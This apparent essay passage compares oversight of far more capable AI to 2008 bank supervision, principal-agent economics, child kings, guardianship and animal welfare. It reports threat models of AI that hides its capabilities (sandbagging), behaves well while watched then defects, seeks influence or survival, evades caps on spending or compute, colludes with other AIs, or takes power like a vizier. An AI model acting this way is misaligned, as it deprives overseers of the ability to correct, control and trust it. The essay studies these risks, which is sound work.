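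The seller doesn't need to be smarter than the buyers or have a better computer, because hiding the lemons is much easier than finding them, just as multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from the product. A very capable AI system might build many things with this property, such as software with a concealed weakness. A slightly less capable AI inspector would not necessarily do better than a human one.

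In some versions of the model, buyers could not prove the tampering even after the losses, so judging by results would fail too. Arora and colleagues do not claim that any bank did this, and say it would be hard to test for in historical data, partly because firms' derivatives trades are not public. They also show that products can be designed to resist tampering in their simple setting. A regulator could then require such designs instead of searching each product for flaws.

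### Did supervisors fail to understand, or fail to act?

The rival explanation of 2008 is that supervisors understood enough but lacked the will, the mandate or the independence to act. The Commission's majority largely takes this view, writing that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it." The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, could have set stricter standards for mortgage lending and didn't. To do so, it needed to know whether lenders were checking that borrowers could repay, but it didn't need to understand CDOs. The financial industry lobbied heavily against regulation, and some firms could choose the regulator they preferred. Regulators did lack power in one large area, because a law passed in 2000 stopped them from regulating derivatives traded privately between firms.

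But the same conclusions say that the authorities lacked "a clear grasp" of the system they oversaw. They thought selling mortgage risk around the world had spread it out, but it had become concentrated in a few large institutions. When two Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed in June 2007, Federal Reserve officials considered them "relatively unique", although many other funds were exposed to the same risks. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what risks Lehman's derivatives contracts posed to others.

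Bankers often understood the products no better than their regulators did. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that a huge holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention." So supervisors could not have learned what they were missing by asking the banks' senior managers.

The commission's six Democrats supported the majority's account and its four Republicans dissented, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*. One dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government intervention in the housing market. The other three, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes. RTTNews quotes them as rejecting "as too simplistic the hypothesis that too little regulation caused the crisis." If they are right, supervisors with more understanding and courage might still have faced a crisis.

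The evidence from Bear Stearns mostly supports the view that supervisors failed to act. The staff had seen the most important dangers and written them down, but the Inspector General found that they behaved as if they had no mandate to demand more capital while the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10%. Lack of understanding probably also made it harder to act, because an overseer who half understands a problem can easily end up deferring to the party that seems to understand it fully. Three monitors who suspected that the ratio was misleading would have had to win an argument with a profitable bank that had far more people working on its models.

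Designers could make an AI overseer report every suspicion, so it could raise concerns more readily than the SEC's staff did. But someone would still have to decide when a suspicion justified shutting down a profitable system, and that person would face the same gap in expertise.

### Simple limits

Overseers who cannot follow the details can still limit something they can measure. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the best-known case for this in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of sight to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that simple rules can likewise outperform complex ones when the future is very uncertain, because complex rules fit the past too closely. Among about 100 large banks, a plain leverage ratio measured before the financial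 crisis predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio did.

The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total exposures, however safe the bank believes them to be. Basel III, the international standard that followed the crisis, requires a ratio of at least 3%. That is a lenient limit, because it allows exposures of up to 33 times capital, about the same multiple as Bear Stearns had. However, the modern calculation also counts some commitments that a balance sheet leaves out.

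Basel III also includes an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at €40 billion and the regulator's standard method puts them at €100 billion. With a floor of 72.5%, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The floor would not raise the requirement for a bank that understated its risk-weighted assets by the 12.5% to 17.5% found in Germany, if its models otherwise agreed with the standard method.

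These limits are only partly in force in 2026. The EU's floor is 55% this year and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, so for now the bank in the example could use €55 billion. Britain plans to introduce its floor in January 2027. American regulators loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks from April 2026. In a summary of their research, Behn and colleagues criticise Basel III for continuing to rely on models and adding more complexity to correct them. They recommend simpler, more transparent rules.

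Simple limits that treat all assets alike also have a drawback, which is that they make safe lending relatively unattractive, since a risky loan earns more and needs no extra capital. Basel II was meant to solve this problem. It therefore makes sense to use a simple limit alongside risk-based rules, as a backstop in case those rules fail.

A crude rule also works only if the overseer can count what the rule limits. In 2006, SEC staff believed Bear Stearns was still adjusting its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, when outsiders would see it. Other firms kept liabilities off their balance sheets. For an AI system, the equivalent of a leverage limit might be a cap on the money it can spend, the computers it can use or the accounts it can enter. An overseer can set such a cap without understanding the system's plans. But a far more capable system would probably find more ways to evade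 the count than bank accountants did, and its owner would have the same reasons as the banks to ask for a higher cap.

### A slow loss and a sudden failure

Supervisors lost their understanding over many years. Subprime lending grew for a decade, and CDOs made from other products took eight years to become the majority of CDOs. The market collapsed much faster. Banks issued about $100 billion of structured products in the second quarter of 2007 and less than $5 billion a quarter in early 2008. One index of subprime mortgage securities rated BBB, the lowest band above junk, fell from as high as 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

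Borrowing explains much of this speed. If a firm's assets are 33 times its equity, a fall of about 3% in their value makes it insolvent. Lenders know this, and overnight lenders can refuse to renew their loans the next morning, so each has reason to pull out before the others. Bear Stearns could survive a gradual loss of confidence only until enough of its lenders expected the others to pull out.

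The error about correlation was also very hard to see before a slump. In the example of the 100 mortgages, there is a nine-in-ten chance that no slump occurs, in which case about eight borrowers default instead of the ten the analyst predicted. Anyone comparing the forecast with the results would conclude that it had been too cautious. The SEC's figures for Bear Stearns were similarly reassuring, since the firm's liquid assets nearly tripled in the ten months before it collapsed.

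Supervisors had some warnings that required no model. By March 2008, investors wanted 4.6 percentage points more interest on a ten-year Bear Stearns bond than on US government debt, up from 3.6 when the bank issued it shortly before. The Inspector General recommended that supervisors respond to such a rise by demanding more capital, even if the bank appears sound. An early enough demand might have helped, but in 2006 the bond's buyers had been no better than the supervisors at seeing the problem.

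AI systems do not depend on overnight loans, so a loss of understanding need not end in the same kind of run. A company that uses AI for one task and can still do it by hand might discover a fault and recover. The closer parallel would be thousands of firms that depend on one model and have dismissed the people who used to do its work. A flaw that appears only in unusual conditions would then affect all of them in the same week, after years without apparent problems.

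## Does economic theory say that a smarter agent leaves its principal worse off?

The bankers of 2008 knew more about their products than their supervisors did, but they were not much smarter. Principal-agent theory, economists' general theory of delegation, might show what happens when the agent is much smarter than the principal. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether it does, and the argument has continued since.

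### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes how people could lose control without a dramatic takeover. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing the number of reported crimes. An AI system with that goal might prevent crime at first, but later discourage complaints and hide the police's failures. People would notice and improve the measure, until the system became too complicated for them to correct. They might keep getting richer, and might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

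Christiano added a second, more sudden danger. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because such systems would try to appear helpful in order to gain it, and appearing helpful scores well in training. They would cooperate until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, and then stop cooperating.

Robin Hanson replied the following month, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), that this did not fit what economists know about agents. An agent can earn an "agency rent", pay beyond what the job costs it, when the principal and rival agents cannot see everything it knows and does.

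A made-up example shows where the rent comes from. A manager's careful work is worth 100 to a company's owner and careless work is worth 70, after the manager's basic salary. Careful work takes extra effort, and the manager would need 6 in extra pay to make up for it. The owner cannot see the effort and can only have the work inspected. Careful work passes 80% of the time and careless work 50%, so the owner offers a bonus *b* for passing. The manager expects to gain 0.8*b* − 6 from careful work and 0.5*b* from careless work, so the manager will be careful only if the bonus is at least 20. A bonus of 20 costs the owner 16 on average, which is 10 more than the manager needed for the effort. That 10 is the rent. The owner keeps 84, but could have paid 6 and kept 94 if the effort had been visible.

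If everything in the example doubles in size, so does the rent. Hanson thought it plausible that AI would follow this pattern: as AI systems became more capable, both they and people would gain more, and more would also be wasted. Christiano's scenario seemed to require rents and losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people ended up worse off, and Hanson knew of no research that supported this. Economists have found that delegation is harder when agents' actions are hidden, results are noisy, an agent is hard to replace or agents can easily coordinate, but they have not found that it is harder when agents are smarter. Most models already assume a perfectly rational agent, and the rents they predict are usually modest. Hanson suspected that even a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with more capable advisers.

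Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, replied to Hanson that advisers have deposed many emperors, kings and tsars. Economists mostly study agents whom courts and rivals can punish, and Armstrong argued that Hanson's conclusion holds only if somebody can still punish a powerful AI. His examples show that agents can betray a principal completely, but not that clever agents do so more often, because he did not count the clever advisers who stayed loyal.

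### Two rational parties do not make a gap

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, looked for models that would settle this question. They searched the literature and asked several economists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They did not explain how they had searched, so they may have missed some. Hanson, who had pointed out that 234,000 works on Google Scholar contained the term "principal-agent", maintained that such models exist and do not produce huge rents. But a reader who asked him for examples reported that the principal was not the weaker reasoner in any of the three papers he suggested.

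Economists have had little reason to model a principal who reasons worse than the agent. When they study people who reason badly, they usually model a consumer or employee dealing with a capable firm, and they treat the firm as the principal.

In the standard models, the agent and the principal are both perfectly rational, and so as intelligent as they can be. The principal lacks certain facts but knows exactly which facts are missing, how likely each possibility is and everything the agent could do. The principal can therefore foresee how the agent will respond to any contract, and will not sign one that is worse than doing without the agent.

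Suppose the manager in the example gets better at making careless work look careful, so it passes inspection more often. An owner who knows the new pass rate will adjust the bonus, but one who believes the rate is still 50% will keep offering 20.

| Chance that careless work passes | Bonus offered by the informed owner | Manager's rent from the informed owner | Informed owner keeps | Uninformed owner keeps |
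|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 84 | 84 |
| 51% | 20.7 | 10.6 | 83.4 | 59.8 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 76 | 58 |
| 64% | 37.5 | 24 | 70 | 57.2 |
| 70% | none | 0 | 70 | 56 |

The informed owner's profit declines gradually and never falls below 70, because once the pass rate exceeds 64%, accepting careless work is cheaper than paying for care. The uninformed owner loses 24 as soon as the pass rate rises by one percentage point, because with a bonus of 20 the manager is then slightly better off being careless. Both owners employ the same manager, so the difference comes entirely from what the owners understand. Most of the models Hanson relied on include only informed owners.

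Christiano suggested in reply to Hanson that economists would normally model a difference in intelligence as a difference in information, and would then find similar costs. This works if the weaker party knows what information it is missing, but the uninformed owner does not know this.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

Even the uninformed owner is fairly safe in this example, because careless work is the worst thing the manager can do. A more capable manager might find something worse. If the manager found a shortcut that always passed inspection, took no effort and cost the owner 1,000, the bonus would pay the manager 20 for taking it, compared with 10 for honest work.

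Carlier and Davidson put a case like this to the economist Daniel Garrett, who imagined a principal paying an AI to reduce carbon dioxide. If the principal did not think of a chemical reaction that would reduce it but have fatal side effects, "she could end up providing incentives to kill everyone." Garrett said this follows so directly from the assumptions that economists may have seen little point in studying it, and that nobody should take their theory to mean it cannot happen.

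Economists have since studied unaware principals in more detail, though in less drastic settings. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a principal offers a set of contracts without realising that some kinds of agent exist. An agent whose costs are higher than the principal imagined is willing to correct the mistake, because otherwise none of the contracts may be worth taking. An agent whose costs are lower says nothing, and when the principal's only mistake is to underestimate how efficient agents can be, no agent corrects it. For instance, if a client believes a job costs any contractor at least £8,000, a contractor who can do it for £3,000 can accept the client's terms and keep the difference.

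This matters for AI because the principal is likely to make that mistake about a rapidly improving system. A self-interested system would have no reason to reveal that it had become more capable than its principal believed. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance in tests "sandbagging".

Agents who do inform an unaware principal may do so selectively. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) summarises a model by Auster and Pavoni in which the agent knows all the available actions and reveals only extreme ones. In another, by Lei and Zhao, the agent mentions only some of the events that could affect a project. Principals who are unaware of more of these events let the agent choose from a large set of projects, so a principal's ignorance may lead it to trust the agent with more.

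Hanson argued that those who think AI is radically different from other agents have to make the case for it, and he kept this view after Carlier and Davidson's review. He argued that real principals are often unaware of things, and that if this mattered much, economists could have built their reputations by modelling it. He said critics should either show that unawareness about AI would be far greater than usual or build the models themselves. Carlier granted that an unprecedented degree of unawareness counts against the scenario, but thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

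Hanson is right that critics must do more than point out that a model has assumptions, since every model has them. But if hardly anyone has looked for a result showing that smarter agents leave their principals worse off, the lack of one is weak evidence that smarter agents are harmless.

### When the agent can take over

Some political scientists were modelling dangerous, able agents long before 2019. In *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja analyse a ruler whose deputy can try to take power in a coup. Competent deputies bring in more revenue, but they are a greater threat and have more to gain from a coup.

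The results depend on how able the ruler is, as Gehlbach explains in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*. An incompetent ruler (Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin of Uganda) appoints no permanent deputy, because keeping one loyal would cost too much. Most rulers choose a deputy of middling ability, as Stalin did with Molotov. Only a very competent ruler, such as Atatürk, can afford a brilliant one. In a separate model, *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* finds that dictators who value economic performance hire abler subordinates and lose power sooner.

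In these models, a more able agent can leave its principal worse off. The models apply to AI only if the AI wants power and could take it. Economists' usual models rule out that possibility by assuming that courts will enforce any contract. The rulers are also safer than an AI's owner might be, because they can judge a candidate's ability before appointing him.

Carlier and Davidson accept that no one could enforce contracts against an AI that police and armies could not restrain. But they argue that people would quickly notice if they could not hold AI systems to their agreements, and would stop using the systems. This argument assumes that people would notice the first serious breach and survive it. People might also tolerate many small breaches because the systems were so useful.

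An AI does not sign contracts, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare giving an AI the right goals to writing a contract that cannot cover every situation. If training gave the AI the right goals, nobody would need to enforce anything.

### Losses after the work is done

When Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether the scenario implied enormous agency rents, he said it did not. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer, and people would probably be richer too. The harm would come later, when people had a smaller share of influence over the future, or if people and AI systems came into conflict. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict.

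Suppose AI systems control 1% of all wealth, their holdings grow by 10% a year and everyone else's grow by 3%. After about 70 years, the AI systems would control half. People would be nearly eight times as rich as at the start, so they would never have lost money by delegating. Principal-agent theory can help estimate how much the AI systems earn, but it does not cover what they do with that money.

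It is also uncertain whether AI systems would keep any rents. Hanson points out that most of the income from their work could go to the companies that own them. If an operator switches a system off after each task, the system has no obvious way to save, although it could perhaps gain influence in some other form.

Competition might hold rents down. Carlier and Davidson note that copying an AI is much easier than training another person, so principals could have many agents to choose from. But competition would not necessarily help in the example of the manager. If a hundred copies applied for the job and one offered to accept a bonus of 10, the owner should refuse, because the copy would then earn 2 from careful work and 5 from careless work. The rent would disappear only if applicants could pay for the job in advance, in which case they would bid up to 10 for it. A company hiring out the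 copies could afford to pay in advance. Copies would be easier to replace than human managers but might also find it easier to coordinate, and Hanson's own list of what makes delegation difficult includes both factors.

*Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents* (Biais and Landier, 2018) gives another reason to doubt that competition would be enough. In its model, complex tasks yield larger rents, so agents prefer to learn complex skills. Competition from older agents only partly limits this, because younger agents have longer careers ahead and are easier to motivate. Complexity and rents therefore rise gradually from one generation to the next. If AI developers likewise profited from making their systems' work harder to follow, competition from older models would restrain them only while those models could still do the work.

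### Recent models of delegating to AI

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should delegate to an AI whose values differ from the principal's. They prove that a principal should hand over every possible decision only if the principal would agree with all the agent's preferences after learning what it believes and values. Handing over a limited set of decisions can make sense even if the agent's values are quite different, provided the agent is better informed or has better options.

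In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one of the two amounts that are not in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, she would average 2.33 by letting him decide. But Bob values an open box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, and this reduces her average to 1.92, slightly less than she would get by always opening the box herself.

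Herrmann and colleagues also consider the agent's reach, meaning the options available to it. In another example, Bob can open two good boxes that Alice cannot, and she would gain by delegating to him even if he charged a moderate fee. But Bob's reach can also include options far worse for Alice than any she could have chosen herself. The framework treats both as perfectly rational, and the calculation requires Alice to have reasonable expectations about Bob's knowledge, values and reach. People dealing with a much more capable AI would probably find its reach the hardest of these to estimate.

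Models from 2026 differ on whether an AI has aims of its own. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a client who delegates to a wealth manager, who delegates to an AI. The AI carries out its specification and has no interests of its own, so it earns no rent, and the client has to worry about the manager's motives and about errors in the specification. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended to give them, including cases where the principal is another language model.

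*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent may keep learning after it receives its authority. In the earlier example, the pass rate could then change after the owner had set the bonus, so even an informed owner would soon be uninformed.

### Gradual and abrupt loss in the theory

The theory mostly predicts that a principal who understands the situation will see their payoff fall gradually, and only down to a certain level. The agent's behaviour can change abruptly without causing an abrupt loss. At a pass rate of 64%, the informed owner stops paying for care and all the work becomes careless, but the owner's profit stays at 70 because care now costs as much as it is worth.

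That lower limit is what the principal could get without relying on the agent, and it can fall too. Christiano argued that a ruler loses out when a neighbouring ruler acquires cleverer advisers, because the first ruler then has to defer more to their own advisers. Similarly, a company that refused to delegate to AI might lose its customers to a company that delegated. Carlier and Davidson note that under enough pressure, such as in a war, a principal might rationally accept a risk of catastrophe that is bad for humanity.

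A principal who misunderstands the situation can suffer abrupt losses, and their size depends on the worst action the agent finds. The theory does not help predict what that action will be, when an AI will find it, or whether people will have thought of it first, so a modeller has to assume the answers.

Economic theory also gives few general rules that would carry over to AI. Economists have found very few general results about the best way to pay an agent whose effort is hidden, according to a standard textbook on contracts that Carlier and Davidson quote. Carlier and Davidson suggest that the history of leaders killed by their own guards, and of how other leaders protected themselves, might offer a closer parallel to the worst AI scenarios.

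## What do children employing adults, and animals living among people, tell us?

Economists have seldom modelled a principal who reasons much worse than the agent, but there are many real examples. Adults run the estates of children, courts appoint guardians for people with dementia, and animals live on farms and in laboratories whose purpose they cannot know. Writers on AI have used these cases to argue both that people would do well alongside far more capable systems and that they would not.

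### A monarch, an heir, some sparrows and a baby

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson illustrates his argument about agency rents with a twelve-year-old monarch who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child would suffer if everyone available for hire became more capable, because the rivals who might expose a dishonest agent would improve too.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now, regardless of what happens later, or Schemers, who want the company for themselves. The child can ask applicants to explain their plans, but cannot tell a good plan from one that merely sounds good. If the child hires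 the applicant whose decisions are closest to their own, the company will be run with an eight-year-old's judgement. A trial period favours whoever makes the child happiest, and a Schemer can behave well until it ends. Cotra compares this hiring process to AI training, which rewards a model for its behaviour without revealing the reasons for it.

The two children seem to have different prospects mainly because their surroundings differ. Hanson's child presumably lives in an ordinary society, with courts and rival advisers. Cotra's child has no trusted adult, sees no CVs and cannot check references, and so cannot tell which applicant is honest. An adult who knew nothing about business and had nobody to ask would also find the choice difficult.

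Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable about sparrows who are tired of building nests and decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a servant. One of them, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The leader replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and most of the flock leaves to look for one. The few who stay behind find it hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on, and worry that the others will return with an egg before they have finished. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. The fable is about the order of the two tasks, which matters because the sparrows have the most power over the owl before it grows up.

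Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, says the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects capable AI agents to try to stay alive and gain control, so he wants developers to give them something like maternal instincts. According to TechCentral.ie, he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. His proposal would therefore give up the power to dismiss an agent, which a principal usually has.

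Saying that a mother is "controlled" by her baby seems too strong. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that evolution wired mothers to protect their babies, and that a mother cannot tolerate the sound of her baby crying. But the baby does not choose the milk, cannot check the dose of a medicine and cannot replace a bad mother. Crying helps only if somebody who hears it wants to respond. The baby is safe because of the mother's motives, and understanding her better would not make it safer.

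The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, describes care as different in kind from a contract. The carer's interests expand to include those of the other, so the two sides are not trading favours. This would make care unusually reliable when one side is more capable, since it doesn't depend on the weaker side catching anything the stronger one does wrong. However, Gopnik wants people to be the parents and AI systems the children, and she points out that children can change or reject the values their parents give them.

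Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun wants systems limited by built-in objectives and guardrails, ranging from empathy to simple rules against running people over. LeCun added that parental instincts also lead people to nurture helpless animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. This example offers limited reassurance, because people often do eat those animals.

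The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the premise that researchers are creating beings. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his reply that they are creating "interactive fiction" instead. If Marcus is right, it may be a mistake to expect an AI to feel anything like a mother's love. But a system without feelings can still do harm, so people would still need a way to make it behave as if it cared.

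### Who protected child kings

Armstrong answered Hanson with examples of real child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He mentions Edward V of England and Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand. Athitayawong's chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong also mentions China's Guangxu Emperor, but Guangxu was 27 when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest. One reader replied that the useful figure would be how often child rulers lose their thrones compared with adults.

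English history doesn't clearly show that child kings were more likely than adult kings to lose the crown. Six boys under 15 became king between 1066 and 1553, and only Edward V lost his crown as a child. Richard II and Henry VI also became king as boys, but they lost their crowns as adults. Six reigns are far too few to establish a rate.

Henry VI became king in 1422, when he was nine months old. His uncle Humphrey, Duke of Gloucester, claimed the regency under the will of the baby's father. The lords refused, gave him the lesser title of protector and left most of the power with a council. The councillors quarrelled for years, but Henry was still king when he began to rule for himself at 15.

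Edward V became king in April 1483, aged 12, and another uncle, Richard, Duke of Gloucester, became his protector. Richard arrested the men who were escorting Edward to London. Dominic Mancini, an Italian visitor who wrote an account that year, reports that the boy defended the advisers his father had chosen for him. In June, Richard executed without trial Lord Hastings, a powerful councillor loyal to Edward. Within two weeks, Richard took the crown. Edward and his younger brother disappeared in the Tower of London.

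The twelve-year-old understood much more than the baby and even objected, but he fared far worse. The main difference seems to have been that other lords restrained Humphrey, while Richard removed the lords who might have restrained him. The two dukes may also have differed in character and opportunity, so two reigns cannot settle why the outcomes differed. They do show that understanding is of little use to a principal who has no power to act on it.

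### Guardians, trustees and stage parents

Modern courts protect many more people than royal councils did. In the United States, a judge can appoint a guardian for an adult who can no longer make decisions. The ward may lose the right to sign contracts, vote, marry, sell property or decide on medical treatment. Most states require the guardian to report on the ward's well-being and account for the ward's money. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues) gives a best estimate of 1.3 million adult guardianship cases.

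Checks on guardians are often poor. Teaster and colleagues found that guardians do not always file their reports and courts do not always review them fully. Most places have no programme for visiting wards to see how they are living. A case may need attention for years after a guardian is appointed, but in some places judges have an incentive to close cases quickly.

*Guardianships* (2010), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, examines 20 cases in which there had been a criminal conviction or a finding of liability. It reports that guardians in these cases took $5.4 million from 158 people, about $34,000 per person. Courts had failed to screen the guardian adequately in six cases and to oversee the guardian afterwards in 12. In Missouri, a former taxi driver embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, whom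 county workers found living in the guardian's filthy basement. GAO's investigators also sought certification as guardians in four states under two false identities, and met the requirements in all four. One identity had bad credit and the other used a dead person's Social Security number.

GAO chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they do not show how common abuse is, and nobody seems to know. GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) found too little data for a national figure, and none of the state experts Teaster and colleagues consulted could collect information on how often guardians commit confirmed abuse. Teaster and colleagues cite a review of press reports, which suggests that financial exploitation happens more often through powers of attorney, which courts generally supervise less, than through guardianship. That might be because courts deter some guardians, or because more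 people use powers of attorney.

These failures did not come from a gap in ability, since judges are about as capable as the guardians they supervise and could follow the accounts if they had the time and staff. An equally capable third party therefore protects people only if it also checks what the guardian does.

Trust law partly avoids this problem by forbidding some conduct outright. A trustee legally owns property but must use it for somebody else, often a child. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court ordered him to hand over the lease and the profits, although nobody had proved fraud. The judge needed to know only who had ended up with the lease, not whether the trustee had tried hard enough to renew it for the child, which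 would have been very difficult to find out.

California protects child performers in a similar way. Jackie Coogan became famous as a child in Charlie Chaplin's film *The Kid* (1921) and earned an estimated $3 million to $4 million. As an adult he found that his mother and stepfather had spent most of it, and he sued but recovered only about $126,000. The state's first Coogan Law, passed in 1939, covered only contracts that a court had approved. Since 2000, employers have generally had to pay 15% of a child's gross earnings into a trust account that the parents cannot touch. The employer and the bank can protect that share without judging whether the parents manage money well. The child also legally owns the other 85%, but still depends largely on the parents to look after it.

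Coogan could sue because he had grown up. Edward III became king at 14, under the control of his mother and her lover, Roger Mortimer. At 17 he had Mortimer seized and executed. A dishonest guardian of a healthy child has to consider that the child will one day be able to read the accounts. The guardian of a person with dementia does not face that risk, and neither would an AI system whose advantage over people kept growing.

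### How animals fare

No animal oversees people the way a court or council does. Animals can signal pain, resist or run away, and this sometimes works. A vet may notice that a cow is limping, and a rider may give up when a horse refuses a fence. But an animal cannot find out what people intend, and its signals protect it only if somebody wants to respond.

Guide dogs come closest to being an exception. Trainers teach them to disobey an order to step into the road when a car is coming, so the dog does overrule its owner. It can do this because it sees the car and the owner does not, and because people wanted a dog that would disobey at such moments. The dog is more capable than its owner in that one respect, so the example does not show that a less capable party can oversee a more capable one.

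An animal's usefulness to people affects how many of them there are more clearly than how well they live. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries took over their work. Chickens are still useful, and people keep more than 20 billion of them, many in crowded sheds where those raised for meat live for about six weeks. A farmer has a financial reason to keep a chicken alive and growing, but not to give it a good life if that costs more than it earns.

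Human affection seems to explain much of the difference in how people treat different species. Pigs are not obviously less intelligent than dogs, but in Europe and America people mostly keep dogs as companions and pigs for meat. The law largely follows these preferences. The main American federal law on animal welfare covers dogs in laboratories, but not farm animals raised for food, or rats and mice bred for research.

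People can also use the law on an animal's behalf. An American campaign group asked New York's courts to release Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had shown signs of recognising herself in a mirror. The state's highest court refused in 2022, by five votes to two. People brought the case and decided it, and Happy's intelligence did not give her any say.

### Oversight, third parties or care

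A weaker party may do well for one of three reasons. It may oversee the stronger party itself, third parties as able as the stronger one may do so on its behalf, or the stronger party may care about it. Comparing cases that differ mainly in one of these respects can help separate the three explanations. The child kings Henry VI and Edward V differed mainly in the third parties around them, and dogs and pigs differ mainly in how people feel about them. In each pair, the two weaker parties fared very differently, although their own ability to oversee anyone was negligible or made no difference.

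In none of these cases did the weaker party do well when the stronger party was indifferent to it and it had no capable ally. Only such a case would show that the weaker party's own oversight can be enough. The lack of such a case is fairly strong evidence against relying on oversight by a party that understands almost nothing, but it is weaker evidence about adults dealing with an AI that is only moderately more capable than they are.

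Protection by third parties is also harder to separate from care than it appears, because a third party able to protect the weak will do so only if it has some motive. Laws against cruelty exist because enough people cared about animals, and the lords who restrained Humphrey had their own reasons to keep a rival from ruling alone. Any AI system that people asked to watch another would also need a motive to protect them.

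### What people can do that children and animals cannot

Adults dealing with AI have advantages over a child with a guardian. They decide how developers train the system, and they can inspect it, test copies of it and have other AI systems check it. Unlike a baby or a chicken, they can also write laws, compare records and refuse to hand over control.

The most important of these differences is that developers can train an AI to shape its behaviour before anyone relies on it, whereas a ward has no influence over the guardian's character. People did something similar when they bred dogs from wolves, but they remained more capable than the dogs.

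Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried to build protective care into small neural networks. In a simulated world, a "child" network can bring water to a thirsty person or earn a reward from its own task. The water is sometimes poisoned and must be replaced first. During training, a "mother" network blocks harmful actions, and the child network learns to reproduce the mother's judgements. Afterwards, the child network scores each action from 0 to 1 for how acceptable it is to the people affected. A veto removes every action that scores below 0.5, if a better one exists, and the network picks the remaining action to which it assigns the highest value.

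Balogh used a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh weaker forms of care. If the network instead multiplied each action's reward by its acceptability, a kind action with a reward of 3 and an acceptability of 1 would be worth 3. A harmful action with an acceptability of 0.2 would be worth more once its reward exceeded 15. With the veto, no reward can make the network choose the harmful action. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

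The experiment shows that care can persist after the overseer leaves, in a world simple enough for a researcher to define harm completely. One version had to distinguish only 27 kinds of situation and action. Balogh did not measure whether the child network was more capable than the mother network, and has no general result on whether a network able to remove the veto would keep it. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that in October 2026 Hinton raised the same doubt about his own proposal, questioning whether a protective disposition would last in systems that can change their own code.

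Training also has the same weakness as Cotra's hiring process. If Saints, Sycophants and Schemers all behave well while watched, rewarding good behaviour does not select the Saints. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and run the same test thousands of times, while the eight-year-old sees each applicant's trial only once. Such inspection could help, but only if developers can recognise a Schemer's motives when they find them.

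Other AI systems could play the role of the trusted adult, which nobody fills in Cotra's story. Hinton also relies on other AIs, and BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him as saying that only caring AIs will protect people from rogue ones. Cotra reports that optimists expect to be able to reward models for exposing one another, while pessimists expect Schemers to cooperate once they are collectively more powerful than people.

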